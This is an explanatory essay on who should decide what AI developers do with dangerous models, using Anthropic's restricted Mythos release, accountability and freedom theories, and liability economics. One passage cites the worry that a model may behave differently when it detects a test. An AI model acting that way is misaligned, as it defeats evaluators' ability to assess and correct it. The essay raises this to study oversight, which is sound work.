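# Who decides what AI companies may do with dangerous capabilities

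## What an AI developer decides, and what accountability means

An AI developer is a company that trains and supplies AI models. A handful of developers build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of these have dangerous capabilities, meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company has mostly decided for itself what to do with such a model. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic had one, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it to some fifty organisations so they could repair their software, and had no plan to offer it to the general public, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos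 Exposed* pointed out that no regulator at the time had the authority to demand this restraint, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to the public.

The flaws were mostly zero-day vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses it. Once the makers disclose and repair it, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is still dangerous on every machine without the repair. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that attackers can use the repair itself to find the bug. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an N-day in Windows. The skill is dual use, because a model that finds a flaw for an engineer to repair will also find it for an attacker.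 A company that withholds the model therefore keeps it from both.

### Seven decisions, and which of them a developer can take back

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who holds the file of weights and has enough computers can run the model. Anyone else has to go through somebody who holds it. Most of what a developer can and cannot take back follows from that. In rough order, the decisions are these:

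1. Train the model. The developer can halt a training run partway and delete the result, though its staff keep what they learned.
2. Use it internally. The usual term is internal deployment, and it covers any use inside the company before or without a release. The developer can switch the model off, but the code it wrote and the research it sped up remain.
3. Give it to selected customers, a restricted release. The developer can cut off their access. They keep whatever they have already found or built.
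4. Sell it to a military. A contract can limit the uses and can end. An operation that relied on the model is final.
5. Release it to the public through a paid service. Users send requests to a model on computers that the developer controls or rents, and never touch the weights, so the developer can change or close the service.
6. Publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Nobody can reverse this.
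7. Withdraw it. This works after any of decisions 2 to 5, and the company can later restore the model. After publication it affects only the company's own copy.

Companies skip steps, and one model can be at two places on the list. Early signs during Mythos's training led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour internal review before staff could use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In June the company released a newer model of the same class in two forms. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that hand risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, and kept Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. So a decision to withhold is also reversible, and in this case Anthropic both made the decision and chose when to relax it.

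Internal use gets less outside attention than release, and arguably deserves more. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, and some never to be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes staff who work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and models that may run code on company servers or launch training runs. A public release brings complaints from users, tests by researchers and press coverage, but internal use brings none of these unless the company chooses to talk about it. Yet the work a model does internally, especially on building its successor, affects what the company can release later and how soon. Even the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to comply with Californian and European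 law, covers models in external use but internal ones only "in some cases". If an authority first examines a model at its release, the company has already made at least two decisions about that model.

Everyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but nobody can do much about it afterwards. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit or cut off users, improve the safeguards or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that the developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main controls then belong to the websites that distribute models and the firms that build on them.

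There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outsiders can then audit the model, run it privately, adapt it to neglected languages and depend less on a few suppliers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) seeks a middle way in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. The choice has become harder as open models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. It also cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, when a company withholds a capability, somebody else may publish something similar within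 a year.

### Accountability as a relation

People use the word accountability loosely, often as praise. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a definition narrow enough to test. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens had the European Union's institutions in mind, but the definition fits a company just as well.

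Bovens's definition excludes much of what is usually called accountability. Transparency alone does not qualify, because published information is not necessarily scrutinized by anyone in particular. Anthropic's system card for Mythos, for example, runs to more than 240 pages and admits to faults in the company's own safety process, but it gave no particular body the right to question the company about them. The document was still a weak form of accountability, because journalists and the public could react to it, and Bovens counts bad publicity as an informal consequence.

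Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability must include punishment. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from a non-committal provision of information. He chose the broader word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results by exposing faults so that parliament applies pressure.

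A later article, Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, meaning good behavior, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement under which somebody can call the actor to account. A company can behave well without any such arrangement. Just Security reached much the same conclusion about Mythos, finding that Anthropic's choices appeared reasonable but the next company's might not.

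Some people doubt that AI developers need a special forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses Hoffman and Beato's case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without asking anyone first. On this view, customers serve as the forum and punish a bad or unexplained product by refusing to deal with its maker. This describes what happens with an unreliable chatbot fairly well, but it works badly for dangerous capabilities. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to punish the model's maker, and the hospital had no part in the sale.

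Bovens's definition also fits AI awkwardly because the forum judges decisions after they are made. He lists a veto among the possible consequences, and he notes that people who expect to answer for a decision often adjust it beforehand. But he distinguishes accountability from control, a wider idea that includes orders and rules laid down in advance. Judgment afterwards may be enough if a developer can still change course. Once it has published the weights of a dangerous model, however, a fine can punish the company but can't recall them. The power to stop a decision therefore needs to be considered separately from the power to punish the developer for it.

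### Four questions

Bovens's elements, with that power treated separately, give four questions to ask about any arrangement for checking a developer. The first is who can see the evidence, including test results, records of internal use and the model itself. The second is who can demand reasons and expect an answer that addresses the evidence. The third is who has stop authority, the power to prevent or halt a training run, internal use or a release, rather than only advise against it. The fourth is who can impose a penalty afterwards, such as a fine, damages, dismissal or the loss of a licence.

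*Who Can Say No?* (2026) uses three similar questions: who checked, who could stop it, and who owns the outcome. It is useful to split the first into who can see the evidence and who can demand reasons, because outsiders often see the evidence without being able to demand reasons. Anthropic gave Mythos to external testers, including government organisations, and used their findings in its own assessment. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final determination about risk. The testers saw evidence, but the procedure did not require the company to justify its conclusion to them.

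The candidates for holding these powers run from inside the company outwards:

- Executives run the company and take most of the seven decisions.
- A board of directors appoints the executives and can overrule them.
- An industry body, or self-regulatory organisation, writes and enforces rules for the companies that fund it, sometimes under a government agency.
- A licensed private verifier is a firm with official permission to test models or audit developers.
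- A resident inspector works inside the company day to day, much as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at nuclear facilities.
- A court rules on cases that prosecutors, regulators or injured people bring.
- An agency applies a law to companies, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it requires drug makers to submit trial plans and results.
- A legislature writes the law and can summon company leaders to explain themselves.
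- An international body acts on powers that states give it by agreement.

| Check | See the evidence | Demand reasons | Stop the decision | Penalise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Yes | Yes, from staff | Yes | Staff only |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can dismiss executives |
| Industry body | If members agree or law requires | Yes, from members | If its rules bind members | Fines or expulsion |
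| Licensed verifier | Yes, within its contract or licence | Yes | If release requires its certificate | Can withdraw the certificate |
| Resident inspector | Yes, continuously | Yes | If law grants it | Refers cases to an agency |
| Court | Within a case | Within a case | By injunction | Yes |
| Agency | If law grants it | If law grants it | If law grants it | If law grants it |
| Legislature | By subpoena | In hearings | By passing a law | Through laws that others enforce |
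| International body | If states agree | If states agree | Usually through states | Usually through states |

No single body needs all four powers. An inspector could see what a company does, an agency could stop it and a court could penalise it. Bovens describes a similar division, in which an ombudsman exposes and parliament compels. Executives come closest to holding all four powers, but their own conduct is in question, so their powers over staff do not make them a forum.

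A formal power can also go unused. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as limited evidence that the oversight works. Industry bodies are at an earlier stage. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, similar to the one that polices American stockbrokers. The White House and several companies later agreed to a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

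### Who decides, and by what standard

Additional forums may disagree with one another. A court, an auditor and a professional association want different information, apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. *LAAF* (2026), a framework that builds on Bovens's definition, therefore treats the standards a forum applies as a separate element of accountability.

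People arguing about AI companies often confuse who should set the standard for acceptable risk with what that standard should be. In autumn 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. That objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if Altman had chosen a very strict standard. Austin also believes that most people would refuse the trade, which is an objection to the standard itself, whether a company or an elected government sets it.

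Anthropic made the decision to withhold Mythos, but no written standard governed it. The company has a safety framework, which consists of published rules for what it will test and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. But the Anthropic system card rated catastrophic risk as low and said in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the framework's requirements. Outsiders therefore had no rule they could use to predict whether the company would do the same next time.

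The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers, but Kwon and Casper found that the accompanying code of practice lets companies define their own thresholds of acceptable risk. Companies also judge which changes to a model are significant enough to require a new assessment. An official enforcing these rules can establish that a company broke its own limit, but has much less basis for showing that the company set the limit too high.

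## Arguments about who has the right to decide

Austin objected that nobody had elected Sam Altman. Other writers say the right to decide belongs to the public, to developers or to elected governments. Some defend the companies mainly out of fear of what a government would do with the same power. These arguments require little data about who decides well, but they rest on premises about AI companies, and some of those premises are weaker than they look.

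### People who bear the risk

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the earth. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but people abroad cannot vote in Texas and have no say over the billionaire. A developer with a dangerous model is in a similar position. Its decisions change the risks that strangers face, and those strangers have almost no influence over the decisions. Under the all-affected principle they should have some, so the developer should not decide alone.

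In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie apply this reasoning to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. They accept that the company was trying to act responsibly, but argue that it was deciding by itself, with limited staff and expertise, which critical systems got defended first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the harm would fall on "people who never had a say".

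The choice of recipients was also partly political, and nobody has authorised a company's staff to settle political questions of this kind. Even if Anthropic had followed the simple rule of giving the model first to credible defenders of the common good, somebody would have had to decide who was credible. An American company will probably think of the firms whose software American customers use, while a citizen of a smaller country might put that country's own cybersecurity agency first. A rule that favoured democracies would be even harder to apply, because the company would have to judge which governments qualify, what to do about an ally that is ceasing to be democratic, and how to answer a powerful autocracy that demands the same access.

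The all-affected principle itself has problems. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. A different group of people would vote on each decision, and people with more at stake might deserve more votes. A Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections. The theorist Robert Goodin accepts the extreme conclusion that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* rejects five reasons for including people because a decision affects them, among them fairness and the protection of their interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that if participation rests on interests, it is not obvious why everyone should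 have an equal say.

A rival principle gives influence over a government to the people under its coercive authority. An AI company coerces nobody, so on this view it doesn't owe outsiders a vote, and outsiders should work through the government that regulates it.

Much of this dispute concerns votes, but hardly anyone proposes a worldwide vote on a model release. Fung and Gray list weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak in a council or a legal duty on the decision-maker to examine the effects on outsiders. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire that signals a need for investigation when a decision harms people who have no way to respond. The Mythos case easily sets off this tripwire, but that doesn't settle what to do next.

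### Power that nobody can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom supports an objection to company control that would apply even if no outsider ever came to harm. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares three views of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, something must block the option you want. A prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, which seems absurd. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and required all of them to be open, including those you don't intend to use. Pettit replies that a doorkeeper might leave every door open but still be able to shut any of them at will. You would then get what you wanted only because the doorkeeper let you. Pettit calls this domination, being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older complaint against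 British rule in similar terms, that people ruled by a kindly master were still subjects.

One argument holds that people are unfree when somebody can interfere with their choices at will and they have no effective way to contest it. An AI developer can grant or deny access to tools on which other people's security depends, and those people cannot contest its decision. By this reasoning, the developer dominates them even if it behaves well.

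Pettit's account fits some of a developer's decisions better than others. If a software maker comes to rely on Mythos to find flaws in its software, Anthropic becomes a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense, because it can cut off the software maker's access. If a criminal attacks someone with an open-weight model, the developer has raised the victim's risk but does not control the victim's choices, so the all-affected principle describes the victim's complaint better. It is also debatable whether a company hinders someone merely by never offering them its product.

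Remedies that depend on the company's goodwill do not meet Pettit's standard. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to multinational technology companies, which citizens of any one state struggle to hold accountable, and recommends giving individuals some counter-control over the companies and their algorithms. One of its suggestions is that developers offer this control themselves, because customers often prefer more control over their data. But a company that offers control to please its customers can withdraw it when doing so is no longer profitable.

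Publishing more information has the same weakness. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) discusses the written principles Anthropic uses to shape its models' behavior and argues that neither openness nor serious thought amounts to democratic authorization. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the related point that companies that imitate public institutions may improve how they exercise their power, but do not explain why their boards and chief executives should hold it. Schneier and Lie nevertheless ask for disclosure first, along with independent audits and funded access for researchers. Starting with disclosure is sensible because people can't contest a decision they know nothing about.

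### What the developer knows

Developers can seriously reply that they should decide because they are the best-informed party. They see a model's capabilities before anyone else does, they understand the tests, and they can act before a danger spreads. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this position "frontier-provider sovereignty" and associates it with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The label is a little unfair, because Wang also reports that Amodei wants technical tests and audits that could block or reverse a release.

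A developer knows the most about its model, but it may know much less about the systems that would be harmed. Schneier and Lie expect Anthropic's Mythos to do best on widely used software of the kind it was trained on, and worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and Anthropic's engineers might not have the expertise to anticipate the attack.

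The developer also has a great deal to gain from one of the answers. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years in OpenAI's safety teams to argue that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its risks. According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then committed not to release such systems unless it could lower the risk. This is one former employee's account, but the general worry about conflicts of interest is familiar. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's advice to judge experts by how they fare against rivals,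 whether other experts agree with them, how often they have been right, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

Rost doubts that anyone can apply these checks properly to the most capable models, because the checks require a community of independent experts at the same level and because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. This weakens the case for outside regulators, who may not understand what they examine, as well as the developer's claim, which rested entirely on superior knowledge.

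Knowing the odds does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent.

Wang therefore divides the authority. The developer's safeguards apply first, but the organisation using the model makes the final decision on particular actions. Suppose an AI agent at a company wants to send a document to an outside law firm. The developer can make the model refuse plainly unsafe requests, but it cannot know whether the company has approved this law firm or this account. The company does know, and it is accountable for mistakes. Wang compares the two kinds of authority on six criteria and rates the developer higher on only one, seeing frontier risks early. The user organisation rates higher on criteria including bearing the consequences, knowing the context and avoiding a concentration of power. To show that concentration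 is a growing concern, Wang cites Stanford figures that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

This division leaves it partly unclear who decides whether to release a dangerous capability. Wang assigns that decision to "provider / upstream authority", which could mean the developer or a public body above it. Wang accepts that governments may impose duties on developers but does not say who prevails when the two disagree. The comparison is also Wang's judgment, made partly to support a governance system Wang designed, and Wang admits that this may bias it. Still, the distinction between a first safeguard and a last word is useful, because seeing the danger first is a good reason to let a developer stop a release at once but a much weaker reason to let it approve one alone.

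### What a company may do with its own model

Another defence of the developer rests on its rights, whether or not it would decide wisely. The company built the model and owns it. People may use their property, choose their customers, say what they think and refuse to take part in what they believe is wrong, and they keep these rights when they form a company. On this view, a government should not dictate what the company does with its model. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, applies this reasoning to what AI products say. It argues that a private company has every right to build its own viewpoint into a product, and that users who dislike the result can leave.

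American lawyers who defend the companies' right to decide cite the First Amendment, which protects speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two doctrines. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and companies have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barthold extends editorial control to a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues instead that a model's answer is nobody's protected speech, because the developer has not thought of most of what the model produces, just as a parent has not thought of most of what a child says. In Salib's view, the First Amendment still applies, but less strictly, as it does to rules about loudspeakers. A legal restriction on publishing AI research would face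 a harder test, because American courts presume that a government may not suppress speech in advance unless it can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

A company's property and speech rights support a refusal much better than they support a release. An owner may generally leave a machine unused, and a firm that turns down a military contract leaves the military free to find another supplier. But a company that publishes the weights of a model that can hack into hospitals exposes strangers to harm, which ownership does not normally give it a right to do. Cato's remark that users may leave does not help those strangers. The speech argument also weakens as a model's output becomes more like a working tool than an opinion. Even the right to refuse is weaker if one company is the only source of a defence that everybody needs, because that company then controls who gets it.

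### National security and elected government

Citizens can't each choose their own national defence, so somebody has to decide for all of them. In a democracy, only a government that voters can remove has the authority to do that. If releasing or withholding a model changes how well a country can defend itself, the government should make that decision. The Trump administration appealed to national security in its dispute with Anthropic. Schneier and Lie, writing about Mythos, also conclude that a for-profit company should not be able to restrict a society's choices about its own security.

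The premise's weak point is who decides whether a matter concerns national security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic to punish an uncooperative company. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* repeats the charge and calls the government's conduct a violation of the First Amendment. The brief is advocacy and does not prove the motive. But if officials can take over a decision just by invoking national security, the premise places no limit on them.

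An elected government includes the legislature as well as the executive branch. Saunders recalls that Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and thinks that only exceptional reasons could justify that sort of secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress prohibit certain high-risk government uses of AI by default. To go ahead with one, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including guardrails, and win approval for it. If the right to decide comes from elections, as this argument assumes, officials need the legislature's authority as well. The argument gives a government good grounds to forbid a dangerous release under a law, but weaker grounds to order an unwilling company to build something.

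### The state as the danger

Some people oppose government control because they distrust governments more than they trust companies. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, by Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, appeared in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of models before release. Loesel argues that if a company needs officials' approval to sell a model, the officials can demand concessions. They might begin by asking for guardrails against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. If companies make the decision, no administration can use approval to make such demands.

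Loesel's evidence comes from China. In 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for publicly available generative AI. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Londono (2026) shares this fear, warning in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a congressional bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

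China is a poor guide to what would happen under independent courts and contested elections, so Loesel goes too far in calling political abuse inevitable. Officials would still have an incentive to abuse the power, because anyone who can refuse approval can demand something in return for granting it. The usual protections are published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal, and none of them requires leaving the decision to the company. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, a few weeks before a release. Officials would then see the evidence but could not stop a company that disliked the findings from going ahead.

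Private companies' independence is also an unreliable check on the state, because it works only when a company chooses to resist, and a company that wants government contracts has reasons not to. Pettit applies the test of domination to relations between citizens and their state as well as among citizens. By that test, an official with unlimited discretion over releases would dominate citizens, as would a company with the same discretion.

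### People outside the developer's country

Most people whom an American model could harm cannot vote in the United States. If the decision moved from Anthropic to the US government, they still could not influence it. The European Union can at least set conditions for models sold there because its market is large, but a small country has little such leverage.

Saunders argues that decision-makers in this position should seek as broad and legitimate an authority as the circumstances allow. At the least, the decision should involve people who have no vast fortune or power at stake. Beyond that, it should involve the legislature, people outside the United States when the whole world bears the risk, and the public, whose opinions somebody should measure. Saunders admits that consultation takes time and may leak secrets to an enemy, but accepts this excuse only when active intelligence points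 to a specific threat. A developer can also ask people about hypothetical cases well before they arise. The weakness of this rule is that the decision-makers themselves judge what the circumstances allow, so a company in a hurry can always claim that they allowed very little.

It is also unclear whether foreigners need a vote. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected. If the wrong is that a release exposes people to attack, then compensation or a treaty might address it better than a vote would.

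An AI project run by several elected governments would represent more people than a national one, but would still leave out most of the world. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks three ways of building advanced AI on seven properties: a private project, a national project, and a US-led partnership of companies and allied democracies. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security against theft, but last on peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The private project comes first on feasibility, because such projects already exist, but last on legitimacy, security and safety. Belfield gives reasons for the rankings but no measurements, and presents them as a contribution to an open debate. The allied project's first place on legitimacy is also only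 relative to the other two projects.

### Rating whole systems of oversight

Rost turns several of these ideas into a scorecard. The paper asks the same six questions about six arrangements and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people concerned could accept, accountability follows Bovens's definition, and non-domination follows Pettit's. The other three are corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt a system), subsidiarity (whether decisions happen at the lowest level that works) and resilience under stress. Four of the six arrangements bear directly on AI developers or their possible regulators:

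| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
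| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |

Rost rates the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI, not its work on drugs. The FDA reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. Its resilience is strained because it has lost about 15% of its staff while submissions increase. These ratings are some evidence that a government can control the release of a product without the political capture that Loesel fears. But most of the 1,250 or so authorised devices are narrow systems, three quarters of them in radiology, and none uses generative AI, so the FDA has not yet faced anything like a frontier model.

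The companies' poor marks depend heavily on the definitions. Rost defines failing legitimacy partly as "decisions made by private actors without accountability to affected populations". Voluntary commitments almost inevitably fit that description, so the rating restates the complaint about company power without adding evidence for it. The marks for corrigibility are inconsistent. The British institute fails because it cannot block a release, but voluntary commitments get a milder rating because companies can correct themselves, even though no outsider can block a release under them either. Rost concedes that another reviewer might rate the commitments as failing here, and that the FDA's accountability might deserve only "adequate", since manufacturers report most problems themselves once a device is on sale.

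Rost made all 36 ratings alone and asks for independent raters to repeat them. Rost also acknowledges that the companies have both the most capable models and the weakest institutions, so six cases cannot show which of the two accounts for the failures.

A more basic limit is that Rost rates the design of institutions, not their performance. Arguments about rights in general have the same limit. They can establish that outsiders who bear a risk may demand reasons, that a company may refuse some kinds of work and challenge an order in court, and that a legislature may forbid a release, but not which of these would recognise a dangerous model in time. An elected body with the right to decide might approve a model that a company with no mandate would have withheld.

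## Economic models of a company's decision to release

Whoever has the right to decide may still decide badly. Economists leave the question of rights aside and ask what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A simple example with invented numbers can show how a company profits from a release that leaves everyone else worse off on balance.

### The company's sum and society's

Take a company that has finished a model and cares only about money. Releasing the model would earn a profit but carries some chance, p, of a disaster that does harm L. The victims would sue, but the company can't pay more than some maximum, A. It therefore releases the model if

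profit > p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. For society, both sides of the sum are different. Users get some benefit beyond what they pay, and the victims suffer the whole harm whether or not anyone compensates them. Society gains only if

profit + benefit to others > p × L

Suppose that in its first year, releasing a model would bring the company $2 billion in profit and its users $5 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. If the company could pay at most $50 billion of that, its expected payment is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it expects to gain $1.5 billion. The expected harm to society is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which exceeds the $7 billion in profit and benefits by $3 billion.

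The two sums give different answers over a wide range of risks:

| Chance of disaster | Society | Company that can pay $50 billion | Company that can pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Gains | Releases | Releases |
| 0.2% to 0.7% | Gains | Releases | Withholds |
| 0.7% to 4% | Loses | Releases | Withholds |
| Above 4% | Loses | Withholds | Withholds |

If the risk is between 0.7% and 4%, the company releases a model that society would be better off without. A company that could pay for all the harm it caused would err the other way and withhold a model with a risk between 0.2% and 0.7%, because it would have to pay for all of the harm but would collect only part of the benefit. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer base a case for regulation on this kind of gap. They argue that when an activity is worth more to society than to the firm, it may be worthwhile to set safety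 standards in advance and exempt firms that comply from some or all liability.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) derives much the same inequality for dangerous activities in general. Its example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose.

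Limited assets also weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Suppose a $400 million safeguard would cut the risk in the example from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm and turn the release from a $3 billion loss into a $1.6 billion gain. But it would reduce the company's expected payments by only $250 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. This assumes strict liability, under which the company is liable for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts treated the safeguard as proper care, the company would buy it because doing so would remove its entire $500 million of expected liability. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives poorly funded firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, though a firm with few enough assets will still be careless.

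Compulsory insurance is one remedy. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $10 billion, so the company would withhold the model. The safeguard would halve the premium, provided the insurer could check that it worked, but $5 billion still exceeds the company's profit. The company would therefore withhold a model that society would want released with the safeguard. If insurers can't observe precautions, Shavell's model predicts that a fully insured firm will take none, because it bears none of the loss. The scheme also needs an insurer that could itself pay $1 trillion. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may shut out firms that ought to take part. A firm could have enough assets to cover the expected harm from its activity but far too few to cover the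 worst case.

### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own risks best, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation has the advantage when a firm might not pay for the harm it causes, either because it lacks the money or because no one sues.

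Shavell formally modeled the trade-off between liability and regulation in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each firm decides how much to spend on care. Under liability, its expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance that somebody sues, times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation still does better than liability if firms are much alike, or if they would rarely have to pay in full.

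Often the best policy is to use both liability and regulation. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard a little lower. But if a firm's assets are small enough relative to the harm, liability adds nothing. The company in the example, which can pay 5% of the damage, looks closer to that case. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. A government with secret intelligence about attackers would be in this position, and could correct companies that underestimate the danger.

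*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more practical case against relying on lawsuits. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first substantive standards, and the industry would face great uncertainty in the meantime. It may also be hard to know whom to sue. The paper's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners and that ran on models from both Alibaba and Anthropic. The paper still predicts that liability will be useful where people deploy and use AI, but not at the frontier of development.

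Regulating precautions also has a gap, as Shavell points out in the 1986 article. A firm that takes every required precaution pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still take up an activity that isn't worth the danger. Rules about safeguards therefore can't replace the power to refuse a release.

### Five companies with the same model

Suppose five companies have equivalent dangerous models, that releasing any of them would be a mistake, and that each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%.

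Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in their model is trying to serve the common good, so the problem does not depend on greed. The most optimistic judge decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that judge is likely to be. They cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

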